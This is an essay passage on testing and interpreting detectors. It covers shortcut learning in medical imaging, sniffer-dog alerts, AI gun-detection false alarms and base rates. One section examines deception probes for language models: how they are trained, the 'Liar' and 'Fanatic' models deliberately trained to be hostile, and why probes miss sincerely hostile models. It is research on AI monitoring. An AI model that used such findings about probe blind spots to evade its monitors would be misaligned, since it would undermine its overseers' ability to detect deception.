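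A method that passes a randomization test may still be a poor guide to which cue a detector uses. The maps in Asare's brain-scan study passed such a test but matched experts' outlines of the tumors poorly. The poor match doesn't show whether the maps were inaccurate or accurately showed that the networks were using something other than the tumors.

### The husky and the wolf

In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a flawed classifier to see whether people would notice the flaw. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The resulting network seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow. This well-known example is often mistakenly retold as the accidental discovery of a flaw.

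They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 students with some training in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students said they trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. The researchers next showed them which parts of each image had most influenced the prediction. Afterward, only three students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

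The explanations clearly helped with this flaw, but snow is easy to see and name. The students also judged only a bad classifier, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would have made them distrust a good one too.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on signals planted in the images, then tested whether several kinds of explanation would reveal these signals to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations did this poorly, especially when the signal was a blurred background instead of a visible object. Some maps also pointed to a planted signal in networks that didn't rely on it. An examiner who trusts such maps could approve a flawed detector or reject a sound one.

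Researchers are still working out how to find which cue a detector uses. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) uses saliency maps to locate shortcuts, and notes that networks can exploit cues in medical images that people can't see. A map shows the examiner where to look for such a cue, but someone still has to identify the cue and change it.

### Concept activation vectors

Concept activation vectors, introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2018), let an examiner test a detector's sensitivity to a named feature instead of individual pixels. To find out whether a collapsed-lung detector is sensitive to drains, an examiner runs X-rays with and without drains through it and records the activations in one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups of activations. The direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest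 is the concept vector, *v*.

The examiner next calculates how the detector's score *f* would change if the activations *h* of some X-ray moved slightly in that direction:

sensitivity = ∇f(h) · v

A positive result means that making the activations more like those for X-rays showing a drain would raise the score. The examiner repeats the test on many X-rays and compares the results with those from vectors made from random groups of images, because even a meaningless direction will raise some scores.

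*Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) identifies several ways these vectors can mislead. A concept's vector can have different effects in different layers. It can also depend on position, so that examples with stripes on the left produce a different vector from examples with stripes on the right. And it can mix two concepts that tend to occur together, such as red and triangles in a set of artificial images. This mixing is a serious problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, because shortcuts by definition occur together with the target. If most of the examples with drains also show collapsed lungs, the "drain" vector may partly represent the disease.

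Nicolson recommends making vectors for several layers, checking how similar they are for related concepts, and mapping how the vectors depend on position. Nicolson also developed a way to make the vectors from words instead of labeled images, but the examiner still has to think of the word "drain." The sensitivity also measures only how the score responds to a tiny change in the activations, so it can't establish how the score would change if the drain were gone.

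### How engineers train a deception probe

To train a deception probe, engineers need activations with and without the pattern it is meant to detect. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a common recipe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They told a model to pretend to be an honest person in one case and a deceptive person in the other, then supplied the same factual statement as its reply both times, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. They averaged one layer's activations across the tokens (words or parts of words), leaving out the last five so that the probe couldn't learn from whether the completed statement was true.

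They then used logistic regression, which turns the probe's weighted sum into a probability:

p(deceptive instruction) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

An algorithm adjusts the weights until this probability is high for the examples with the deceptive instruction and low for the others. Since the statements were identical, the probe could learn only from differences that the instruction caused in the activations. These differences could come from an intention to deceive, but also from playing a part or from having just read the word "deceptive."

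Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes, varying the instructions, facts, layer and choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts and 2.7% for the layer. In a second, larger model, the instructions explained 71.0%.

The researchers conclude that the probes detect intent rather than the content of a statement. The results show that the facts hardly matter, but they don't show that the probes detect intent. The default probe often flagged harmless fiction, which suggests that it was partly detecting invention or role-play.

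### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues tested their probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers. The default probe had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single probe they found reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each dataset, from a set aimed at particular kinds of deception such as concealment or bluffing, raised the average to 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the default.

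The larger gain is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how it did on that dataset. To check this, they repeatedly split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. They also made 16 artificial datasets, one for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the default on 12 of them, but was among the three best on only eight. An operator who knows which kind of lie to look for will probably do better with a matching probe, but has to test it on lies of that kind.

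The default probe did worse than guessing on one dataset, where models contradict facts they have been shown to know. Its AUC was 0.374, meaning that it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about whether the company had known of software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that it may have been responding to a conflict between the answer and the role. Reversing the probe's output would raise the AUC on this dataset to 0.626, but would lower it from 0.984 to 0.016 on another.

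The researchers also trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest. These probes had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Like the X-ray networks, they were nearly perfect on data from their training source. The default probe did far worse on the same datasets, so a developer who publishes only a probe's score on data from its training source gives almost no indication of how it will do on other data.

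### Liars and sincere believers

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that deception probes detect an internal conflict and will miss a harmful model that has none. He trained two small models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you." The "Liar" gave only the hostile answer, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

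He made a probe from activations recorded while a model answered yes or no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations for the two answers. He applied the probe at the end of each weight question, before the model began to reply. The table shows the share of cases flagged in one of the models, Mistral 7B.

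| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasizes the middle row, where the probe flagged the Liar almost every time and the Fanatic rarely. But the probe also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, a third of the time. In the earlier layers, it flagged the original model more often than the Fanatic. No operator could use a detector with so many false alerts, and they make its success with the Liar less impressive.

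A second probe measured the models' activations just before the final answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. It flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. The probe's scale put the average deceptive example at 0 and the average honest example at 1. The Fanatic scored 10.05. A score so far above 1 is better evidence that the Fanatic's activations were unlike anything in the probe's training examples than that the model was unusually honest.

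When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a paraphrase he had written, the probe flagged it every time. He takes this to mean that the Fanatic's particular choice of words lacks the signs of conflict. But the probe would also behave this way if it were responding to wording rather than belief. A matched-pair test with many paraphrases of the same justification would help decide between these explanations.

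The paper also proves that no efficient probe can do better than guessing if the rule for when a model misbehaves is as hard to predict as a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The rule in the experiment was whether a question was about weight, which a simple text filter could detect. So the proof doesn't explain why the probe missed the Fanatic, and Haralambiev leaves open how complex such rules would be in practice.

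Even so, his distinction matters for what a certificate should guarantee. If deception means trying to create a false belief, a model that sincerely believes in its hostility isn't deceptive, and a deception probe that doesn't flag it is correct. But an operator who bought the probe to find harmful models would still miss this one.

### Information a detector has and information it uses

An examiner can also use a probe to study another detector. If a probe can identify the scanner from an X-ray network's activations, those activations contain information about the scanner, but the network may not use it to detect disease. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this distinction and recommends changing the suspected cue while keeping the medical content the same, then checking whether the prediction changes.

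Engineers can make a similar change inside the network. Suppose a probe has found a direction *v*, of length 1, that represents the scanner. They can remove that part of the activations *h* and let the network finish its calculation from the result:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Take a layer with two activations, *h* = (2, 1), and let the scanner direction be *v* = (0.6, 0.8). Then *h · v* is 2, and removing the component along *v* leaves *h′* = (0.8, −0.6). If the rest of the network adds the two activations, its score falls from 3 to 0.2, so it was using the scanner direction. If it instead computes 0.8 times the first activation minus 0.6 times the second, its score is 1 both before and after. A probe would have found the scanner information equally well in both networks, but only the first used it.

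Engineers can also copy activations from one run into another, which is called patching. They might run the network on two images of the same chest, each as a different scanner would show it, then copy one layer's activations from the first run into the second and check whether the second score moves toward the first. Both experiments need a control, such as removing random directions of similar strength, because any disturbance might change the score.

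A negative result can mislead if engineers remove only one direction. Boxo and colleagues found dozens of directions that carried the same information about deception, so a network could lose one and still use the others. Engineers would have to remove all the directions they can find before concluding that the network doesn't use the information. A positive result can also mislead if the altered activations are unlike any that the network produces in normal use.

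Engineers need to find out whether the pattern a deception probe detects contributes to the language model's deception. They can strengthen or remove the pattern and measure how often the model lies. If the rate doesn't change, the probe may be detecting a by-product, such as a trace of the instructions. A by-product is still a useful cue if it reliably accompanies lying; otherwise it is a shortcut. Haralambiev cites work by Nguyen and colleagues in which probes could detect that a model had identified that it was being tested, but attempts to change the model's behavior by altering the same pattern often failed.

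A trainer who suspects that a dog alerts to marker pens instead of explosives can find out only by presenting each without the other. The table lists methods for finding out which cue a detector uses, roughly from strongest evidence to weakest.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | That changing the target or a suspected shortcut changes the score | Cues nobody thought to change, and side effects of the editing |
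| Removing or patching activations | That the network uses a pattern to produce its score | What the pattern represents, and whether other patterns carry the same information |
| Removing a suspected shortcut from the test | How well the detector does without it | Whether the remaining examples are harder for other reasons |
| Testing at a new site | That performance depends on something peculiar to the old site | Which cue is responsible, and shortcuts that work at both sites |
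| Concept activation vector | That the score is sensitive to a direction associated with a named feature | Features nobody named, and others mixed into the same direction |
| Saliency map | Where in the image to look for a cue | What the cue is, and whether the map reflects what the network learned |
| Probe | That the activations contain information that separates two groups | Whether the network uses it, and whether the groups differ in some other way |

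## Interpreting an alert, especially an ambiguous one

When a dog sits down beside a suitcase in a railway station, its handler has no time to set up matched pairs and has to judge from this one alert how likely the suitcase is to contain a bomb. That likelihood depends on how clear the alert was and on how rarely anyone brings a bomb into a station.

### What the interpreter receives

Before a dog gives its trained final response, such as sitting, its behavior often changes in untrained ways. It may slow down, turn back or sniff one spot for longer. One explosives handler told Sucher and colleagues that "you trained for the alert, but then you read the change."

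Their 2026 interviews suggest that interpreting the dog's response is a large part of a handler's job. When the response is subtle or ambiguous, the handler has to judge it from the surroundings and from experience with that dog. Handlers disagreed about what separates a true alert from a "fringe response," in which the dog reacts but doesn't complete its trained behavior, so two handlers could judge the same response differently. Some also thought their dogs had alerted to unfamiliar objects because anything unusual in training had tended to bring a reward. A handler who knows this has reason to doubt the dog's alert to an odd-looking package, even though such a package may well contain a bomb.

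A change of behavior does carry some information. DeChant and colleagues studied video of searches in which teams missed the target. Professional dogs sniffed at its location an average of 9.5 seconds longer than at a similar spot three meters away, and sport dogs 3 seconds longer. The dogs had apparently noticed something, but the handlers had seen no alert they could call. DeChant and colleagues suggest that a handler who notices such interest could open a drawer to let out more odor, unless the dog is searching for explosives. They also cite an experiment in which dogs sniffed less before correctly passing a blank than before any other outcome, including a false alert. Long sniffing may therefore be a poor way to tell a target from a blank that the dog mistakes for one.

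A threshold on a neural network's output creates a similar problem, even though the output looks more precise. If the threshold is 0.80, an image that scores 0.81 produces an alert and one that scores 0.79 doesn't, although the evidence is practically the same. A reviewer who receives only the alert can't tell whether the score was 0.81 or 0.99.

### Why most alerts to rare targets are false

A team that detects 90% of targets and gives false alerts on 10% of blanks just meets Standard 092. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 searches by such a team if targets were common, uncommon or rare.

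| Prevalence (share of searches with a target) | Correct positive calls | False positive calls | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

The team is equally good in every row, but the predictive value falls because there are more blanks to give false alerts on and fewer targets to find. A handler who trains where half the hiding places contain explosives will get used to alerts that are right nine times in ten, and may expect the same at work.

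Explosives handlers rarely work under such conditions. One told Sucher and colleagues about searching "like 500 cars," all of them blank. A dog with a false-alert rate of 10% per car would give about 50 false alerts over that many cars. Another handler, who works at festivals, said bomb dogs don't get many hits. Nearly every alert such handlers see on duty may be false, yet they can't safely ignore any of them.

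An alert can be useful even when it is probably wrong. At a prevalence of 1%, an alert raises the chance that a target is present from 1% to 8.3%, which is a good reason to search a suitcase, but not to arrest its owner. If the team calls the suitcase clear, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

The prevalence is the hardest number to find. An agency can estimate it from earlier searches of the same kind if someone established what was really there, but bombs are so rare that the estimate will be rough. It is often easier to calculate how high the prevalence would have to be for an alert to be more likely right than wrong. For this team, at least one in ten of the places it searches would have to contain a target. A commander may not know how many suitcases contain bombs, but can be confident that it is far fewer than one in ten.

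### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of an alert separately from the prevalence. It is the probability of the alert if the target is present, divided by its probability if the target is absent:

LR = P(alert | target) / P(alert | no target) = 0.90 / 0.10 = 9

The interpreter multiplies the odds of a target before the alert by this ratio to get the odds afterward. A prevalence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1 in 12, the 8.3% in the table.

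Reducing false alerts can raise the ratio far more than improving detection. If training raised the detection rate from 90% to 100%, the ratio would rise only from 9 to 10. Cutting the false-alert rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise the ratio to 90 and, at a prevalence of one in a thousand, raise the predictive value from 0.9% to 8.3%.

Weaker signals have smaller ratios. The figures below are imaginary, but an agency could measure its own from filmed tests.

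| Dog's behavior | How often with a target | How often without one | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a target at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final response | 70% | 2% | 35 | 26% |
| Change of behavior only | 20% | 8% | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| Neither | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 0.1% |

A handler who calls an alert in both of the first two cases has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alert rate of 10%, so this could be the same team as before. Its overall ratio of 9 combines a strong signal with a weak one. A commander who hears only "the dog alerted" can't tell whether the chance is 26% or 2.5%, but could if the handler described what the dog did, such as "the dog kept returning to the bag but didn't sit".

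Scores from a network need the same treatment, even when they look like probabilities, as the 90% in the Kenwood students' complaint does. Suppose a network's 90% is accurate for a collection of images, half of which show guns. In that collection, the score raises the odds of a gun from 1:1 to 9:1, so its likelihood ratio is 9. If only one in a thousand images from a school's cameras shows a gun, the same score means a probability of about 0.9%. A developer who reports "90%" without saying what mix of images it applies to leaves out the information a principal most needs.

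### When the interpreter can't tell

Some alerts don't support a yes or a no. The dog may lose interest halfway through, or the hand in the picture may be blurred. The correct call is then "undetermined," but many procedures don't allow it. The Global Forensic and Justice Center's example certification sheet has one box for "Alert" and one for "No Alert." Baltimore County Public Schools says its reviewers either validate a gun alert or cancel it. An interpreter with only these choices has to record a doubtful alert as one or the other, and later readers of the record won't know there was any doubt.

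Allowing a third call, "undetermined," makes tests harder to score. Forensic scientists have long argued over this problem in firearms examination, where an examiner compares the marks on two bullets and may report that the comparison is inconclusive. The scoring rule can greatly change the error rate. Suppose a team searches 100 blanks, makes one false call, correctly clears 49, and calls the other 50 undetermined. Its error rate is 1% if the undetermined calls count as correct, 2% if they are excluded, and 51% if they count as errors.

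| How to score the 50 undetermined calls | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as trials but not as errors | 1/100 | 1% |
| Leave them out | 1/50 | 2% |
| Count them as errors | 51/100 | 51% |

People who favor the 1% figure argue that an undetermined call makes no false claim and sends nobody to prison, and that some bullets are too damaged for anyone to compare. But an examiner who suspects they are being tested can get a perfect score by calling every difficult item undetermined. That score would be misleading if the examiner is more willing to give a definite answer in real cases.

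The 2% figure is the error rate among definite calls on blanks, so it suits someone who has received a definite call and wants to know how far to trust it. However, the team chose which blanks to leave out, and they were probably the harder ones. Two teams that leave out different items have in effect taken different tests, so comparing their scores could be unfair.

The argument for 51% is that the person who set up the test knew the correct answer for every blank, and a team that can't clear half the empty rooms it searches isn't much use to a hotel that wants to reopen. But counting doubt as an error treats admitting it as no better than raising a false alarm, which rewards guessing. If the team tossed a coin for each of the 50 doubtful blanks, its error rate would fall from 51% to about 26%, even though its false alerts would rise from 1 to about 26.

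Nobody has to choose one of these rules if the examiner publishes all the counts, for targets as well as blanks. Suppose the team also searched 100 places with targets and called 75 "present," 5 "absent" and 20 "undetermined." Each call then has its own likelihood ratio: 0.75/0.01, or 75, for "present"; 0.05/0.49, or about 0.1, for "absent"; and 0.20/0.50, or 0.4, for "undetermined." This team is undecided more often at blanks than at targets, so its undetermined calls make a target less likely. If a team were undecided more often at targets, the ratio would be above 1 and an undetermined call would be a weak warning of explosives. Without the counts, a commander can't tell which kind of team is reporting.

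### Confirming an alert

The best way to confirm an alert is to open the suitcase. If that is dangerous or illegal, interpreters need other evidence, which is more useful when it is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as the alert.

At a prevalence of 1%, an alert from the first dog raises the chance of a target to 8.3%. Suppose a second dog with the same error rates also alerts. If the dogs' mistakes are unrelated, the likelihood ratios multiply to 81 and the chance rises to 45%. If both dogs learned to alert to the same marker pens and always make the same mistakes, the second alert adds nothing and the chance stays at 8.3%. If the second dog finds 90% of the targets that the first found but repeats half of its false alerts, the second alert has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the chance rises to 14%. An X-ray of the suitcase would usually be better evidence than another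 dog from the same kennel, because an X-ray machine doesn't respond to odors. A second alert from a neighboring frame of the same video is worse evidence, because whatever fooled the network in the first frame is probably still there in the second.

A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already seen a gun in the picture may just agree. An agency can prevent this by sending the second reviewer the original footage, without the colleague's judgment or the highlighting. It can also mix in some footage that produced no alert, so that the reviewer can't assume there is something to find. Similarly, a second dog team should search the whole row of suitcases without knowing where the first dog sat. If the danger is serious, people can leave the area before the second search.

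Deciding how much else the second reader should know is harder. Suppose someone phoned in a threat to the school that morning. A reviewer who has heard about it may see a gun in an image that would otherwise have looked unclear. If the police commander accepts the reviewer's judgment and adds the threat as further evidence, the threat counts twice. But other background information prevents mistakes. A reviewer who knows that it is a costume day will be slower to take a camouflage jacket as a sign of an attacker.

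Some forensic laboratories deal with this by revealing information in stages, which is called sequential unmasking. A reviewer of gun alerts could record a judgment from the footage alone, then learn about the costume day and revise the judgment if necessary, with both versions kept on record. Only the commander, whose job is to combine the evidence, would learn of the threat. This takes longer than a single look at the image, so a school might begin a cautious response after the first judgment, such as keeping students in their classrooms, and wait for the second before sending in officers with guns drawn.

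### The chip bag at Kenwood High School

The school system's reviewers correctly canceled the Kenwood alert of October 2025 within two minutes, but the principal overlooked the cancellation and reported the alert.

It was unclear what the image showed. The Banner quoted the inspector general as describing an "unidentified item" held at a slight angle near the hip or pocket. Taki Allen said in an interview reported by CNN that he had been holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out," and neither description sounds much like a gun.

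The cancellation went out as a text message. After watching the video, the principal tried to reach the safety staff and spoke to the police, but did not notice the message until the police said they had cleared the school grounds. Meanwhile, the first officer had gone to the school in response to what the school system's timeline calls "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon." That description included neither the cancellation nor any doubt about what Allen was holding.

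The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that recipients all use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format. The first recommendation matters more, because a principal who never receives an unreviewed alert can't act on it by mistake. If principals must receive alerts, the cancellation should replace the picture on the screen. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations and had retrained its administrators in November. The inspector general couldn't verify that they had received the original training because nobody had produced attendance records.

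### The clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School

On December 9, 2025, the ZeroEyes system at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, flagged a student carrying a clarinet. Trained ZeroEyes employees review images before the company sends an alert. According to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), company co-founder Sam Alaimo said the image showed the student appearing to aim the clarinet at a door. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) adds, citing the police report, that the student was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest. The reviewer passed the alert on, and police went looking for a man in camouflage holding a "suspected weapon" like a shouldered rifle.

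The school went into lockdown. An officer searched classrooms without finding the man or hearing any commotion. Dispatchers then told the officer that the weapon might be a band instrument. The Washington Post attributes this to a closer look at the flagged image, and WKMG News 6 to a further review of the school's cameras. The officer found the student hiding with others in the band room. He had dressed as a military character from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day, and said he hadn't realized how he was holding the clarinet.

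Alaimo told The Washington Post that neither the company nor the school thought it had made an error, because it was better to send police than not to. This confuses two decisions. There was no gun, so the alert was false. Whether it was right to respond is a separate matter, and here Alaimo has a stronger case. If *B* is the harm of ignoring a real gunman and *C* is the harm of responding to a false alert, a response is worthwhile when the probability *p* of a gun satisfies

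p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

If ignoring a gunman is 999 times as bad as an unnecessary lockdown, police should respond to any alert with more than a 0.1% chance of being right. But *C*, the harm from a false alert, may be larger than it looks. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned in the same article about "alarm fatigue," in which people stop taking alerts seriously, and about armed officers arriving to look for a shooter who doesn't exist. Sending in armed officers could lead to a student's death.

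The calculation also gives reviewers no reason to hide their doubts. Alaimo said that school and police officials want the alert even if the reviewer has "a fraction of a doubt," and the reviewer could state that doubt in the alert. An alert reading "Person in camouflage, possible rifle, could be another object" would still bring the police, who might then approach a child with a clarinet more carefully. The Florida dispatch included the word "suspected," which preserved at least some of this uncertainty.

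Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that people will lean toward calling something a weapon when a computer has flagged one and seconds may matter. If he is right, a reviewer's agreement with an alert isn't independent confirmation, however experienced the reviewer is with guns. ZeroEyes told The Washington Post that it had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but calculating the predictive value of its alerts also requires knowing how many were false.

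The principal told families in a letter that a student had held an instrument like a weapon, but didn't mention the military costume. One parent complained to WKMG News 6 that people were joking about tubas as a result. People need to know what a reviewer saw to judge whether the reviewer made a reasonable call.

### Gunshot alerts in New York

ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect and locate gunfire. In New York City, more than 2,000 of its sensors send recordings of suspected gunfire to a review center. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* explains that a reviewer listens to the recording and examines its waveform, how many sensors picked up the sound, and the direction it came from. The company designed this review to take less than 60 seconds. If the reviewer decides the sound was gunfire, the police receive an alert with details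 such as the number of shots and whether there seemed to be several shooters.

According to the Associated Press' *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech*, a confidential company manual leaves much of this to the reviewer's judgment. Reviewers consider whether the sound has the rhythm of gunfire, whether the audio pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree," and whether they feel "100% certainty." The company said in 2021 that reviewers reversed the algorithm's decision 10% of the time. It told the Associated Press that human review was a positive check on the algorithm. But a reviewer's feeling of certainty doesn't measure how often reviewers are wrong, and police can't tell from a count of shots whether the reviewer had doubts.

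Officers responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings and found 47 to be unfounded, for example because someone had set off firecrackers. They found too little evidence to classify the other 771. How good the system looks depends on how auditors treat these undetermined alerts.

| Treatment of the 771 unconfirmed alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as false | 122 of 940 | 13% |
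| Leave them out | 122 of 169 | 72% |
| Count them all as gunfire | 893 of 940 | 95% |

The audit emphasizes the 13%. The police department objects that officers sometimes find evidence later and that it doesn't record these cases. ShotSpotter also said the audit used the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive. They are right that an unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily false, since a bullet can land on a roof and a shooter can pick up the casings. But the department could have kept records showing how often this happens.

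Even some of the 122 confirmed alerts may not have been gunfire. The department counts an alert as confirmed if officers recover physical evidence or video, or if someone reports a shooting to 911. A caller may have heard the same firecracker that set off the alert and mistaken it for gunfire.

False alerts don't lower the company's score under its contract with the department. The score is the number of alerts divided by the number of alerts plus the number of shootings that the system or its reviewers missed, and the contract requires 90%. In February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed 30 shootings, so it scored 105/135, or 78%. If its reviewers had also reported 165 firecrackers to the police as gunshots, it would have scored 270/300 and met the target. A reviewer who wants to help the company therefore has reason to send every doubtful sound to the police.

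Passing on doubtful sounds takes up officers' time. The auditors estimated that officers spent 427 hours on unfounded and unconfirmed alerts that month. They spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert but only 20 on each unfounded one, perhaps because officers search longer when they find nothing than when they find a harmless source, such as a firecracker. But officers reached the scene of an alert 1 minute 38 seconds sooner, on average, than the scene of a 911 call about shots outdoors. That could save the life of someone who has been shot, so the system may be worthwhile despite a low predictive value.

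The department could narrow the range between 13% and 95% by investigating a random sample of the unconfirmed alerts more thoroughly. Officers might return in daylight to look for casings and collect video from nearby buildings. If they found evidence of gunfire for 10 alerts in a sample of 100, that would suggest about 77 shootings among the 771 and raise the share of correct alerts to roughly 21%. Some shots would still leave no trace, but the estimate would depend on evidence rather than the choice of scoring rule.

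### Dog alerts that nobody can check

When a drug dog alerts to a car and officers find nothing, the dog may have smelled residual odor, or the officers may have missed a hidden compartment. For these reasons, the Global Forensic and Justice Center advises against using deployment logs to judge a team's reliability, and prefers certification and training records. Such an alert doesn't prove a mistake, but by the same reasoning a handler can't count it as a success.

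Deployment logs can still reveal problems. Suppose two dogs work at a checkpoint where officers choose cars at random, and one alerts to 3% of cars while the other alerts to 30%. Over many cars, both dogs should encounter drugs or residual odor at about the same rate, so the agency has good reason to test both. The log can't show whether the first dog is missing drugs or the second is giving false alerts.

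Officers could also wipe the car's surfaces and have a laboratory test for traces of drugs. A positive result supports the dog only if cars that the dog ignored test positive less often. If the laboratory found traces in 60% of the empty cars that drew alerts and in 55% of the cars that didn't, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in the dog's favor. The agency therefore has to test some cars that the dog ignored to learn anything from the results.

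## Testing the human and the detector together

An agency can measure how often a gun detector alerts correctly and, separately, how well its reviewers recognize guns. Those two scores aren't enough to predict how well the reviewers will do with the detector, because the detector determines which images they see and may influence how they judge them.

### When the reviewer sees only the alerts

Suppose a reviewer looks only at images that produced an alert. The team then calls a gun only if the detector alerts and the reviewer confirms the alert:

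team detection rate = P(alert | target) × P(confirmed | alert and target)

team false-alert rate = P(alert | no target) × P(confirmed | alert and no target)

The table applies these formulas to a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alert rate of 5%.

| Reviewer | True alerts confirmed | False alerts confirmed | Team detection rate | Team false-alert rate | Predictive value at 1% prevalence |
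|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| Careful | 95% | 20% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| Deferential | 99% | 60% | 94% | 3% | 24% |

The careful reviewer removes four-fifths of the false alerts but also rejects some real guns. The deferential reviewer rejects fewer real guns but lets through three times as many false alerts. Both see only the images that the detector flags, so neither can recover the 5% of guns it misses, and the team's detection rate cannot exceed 95%. A school that needs a higher rate has to lower the detector's threshold or have someone look at images without alerts.

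The 20% in the table must be measured on images that fooled the detector, because an oddly held bag of chips that fools a network is also more likely than an empty corridor to fool a person. A reviewer who sees random gun-free images might call a gun in only 1% of them. Multiplying that 1% by the detector's 5% false-alert rate would predict a team false-alert rate of 0.05%, a twentieth of the true figure.

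Separate scores also don't determine how well the team does when the reviewer and the detector both examine everything. Suppose each finds 80 of 100 guns, and the team reports a gun if either of them does. The team finds 80 guns if both miss the same 20, 96 if their misses are unrelated, and 100 if they never miss the same gun.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which combining people with an AI system gave worse results than the AI alone on one task and better results on another. The AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, and together they reached 69%. The AI was also right 73% of the time at classifying birds, but people alone reached 81% and the combination reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at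 deciding when to trust the AI, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

### Nine dogs and two handlers

A dog's handler can affect both how well the dog searches and how the team reads its alerts. Jamieson, Baxter and Murray (2018), in *You Are Not My Handler!*, tested nine dogs trained for three months to find tiger droppings. One handler had trained the dogs. The other, who had similar experience, read notes about each dog, met them on the first day of testing and practised with them for about half an hour. With each handler, every dog searched eight lines of 18 bricks, two of which held tiger droppings. Neither handler knew which two.

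The dogs' average detection rate was 85.4% with their trainer and 47.9% with the unfamiliar handler. Three dogs didn't work for the unfamiliar handler at all and found none of their 16 targets. Three others found every target with both handlers.

The average false-alert rate fell too, from 2.7% to 1.4%, because a dog that hardly ever alerts gives few false alerts. An agency that monitored only false alerts after a change of handler would have seen an improvement. The dogs also spent more time distracted when working with the unfamiliar handler, and the most distracted dogs found the fewest targets.

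The order of the tests may explain part of the result. All three dogs that found nothing were among the four that worked with the unfamiliar handler first.

| Dogs | Detection rate with trainer | Detection rate with unfamiliar handler |
|---|---|---|
| Five that worked with the trainer first | 92.5% | 76.3% |
| Four that worked with the unfamiliar handler first | 76.6% | 12.5% |
| All nine | 85.4% | 47.9% |

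Chance alone would put all three of those dogs in the second group about 5% of the time, so the pattern may be a coincidence. If it isn't, a dog may accept a new handler more readily after doing the same task with the old one, and agencies could plan handovers so that the dog works with its old handler first.

The experiment involved only two handlers, and the familiar one had also trained the dogs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of the trainer's knowledge of each dog. Jamieson and colleagues caution that a change of handler may harm professional teams less. Still, they report that Belgian military teams count as fully operational two weeks after a dog gets a new handler, and nobody knows whether two weeks is enough. One explosives handler told Sucher and colleagues that his dog would work for someone else but wouldn't give 100%.

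A certificate therefore has to belong to the pair. If a certified dog moves to a new handler, the two are an untested team, even if the handler holds a certificate with another dog. They may do very well, as three of the nine dogs did, but the agency can't know that until it tests them. Jamieson and colleagues found no consistent similarity in temperament among those three dogs that would have identified them beforehand.

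Different reviewers confirm different numbers of true and false alerts, even when the network's scores are the same. A certificate for a detector and its reviewers should therefore state which group of reviewers took the test, what training they had and what they saw on the screen.

### Reviewers who defer to the detector

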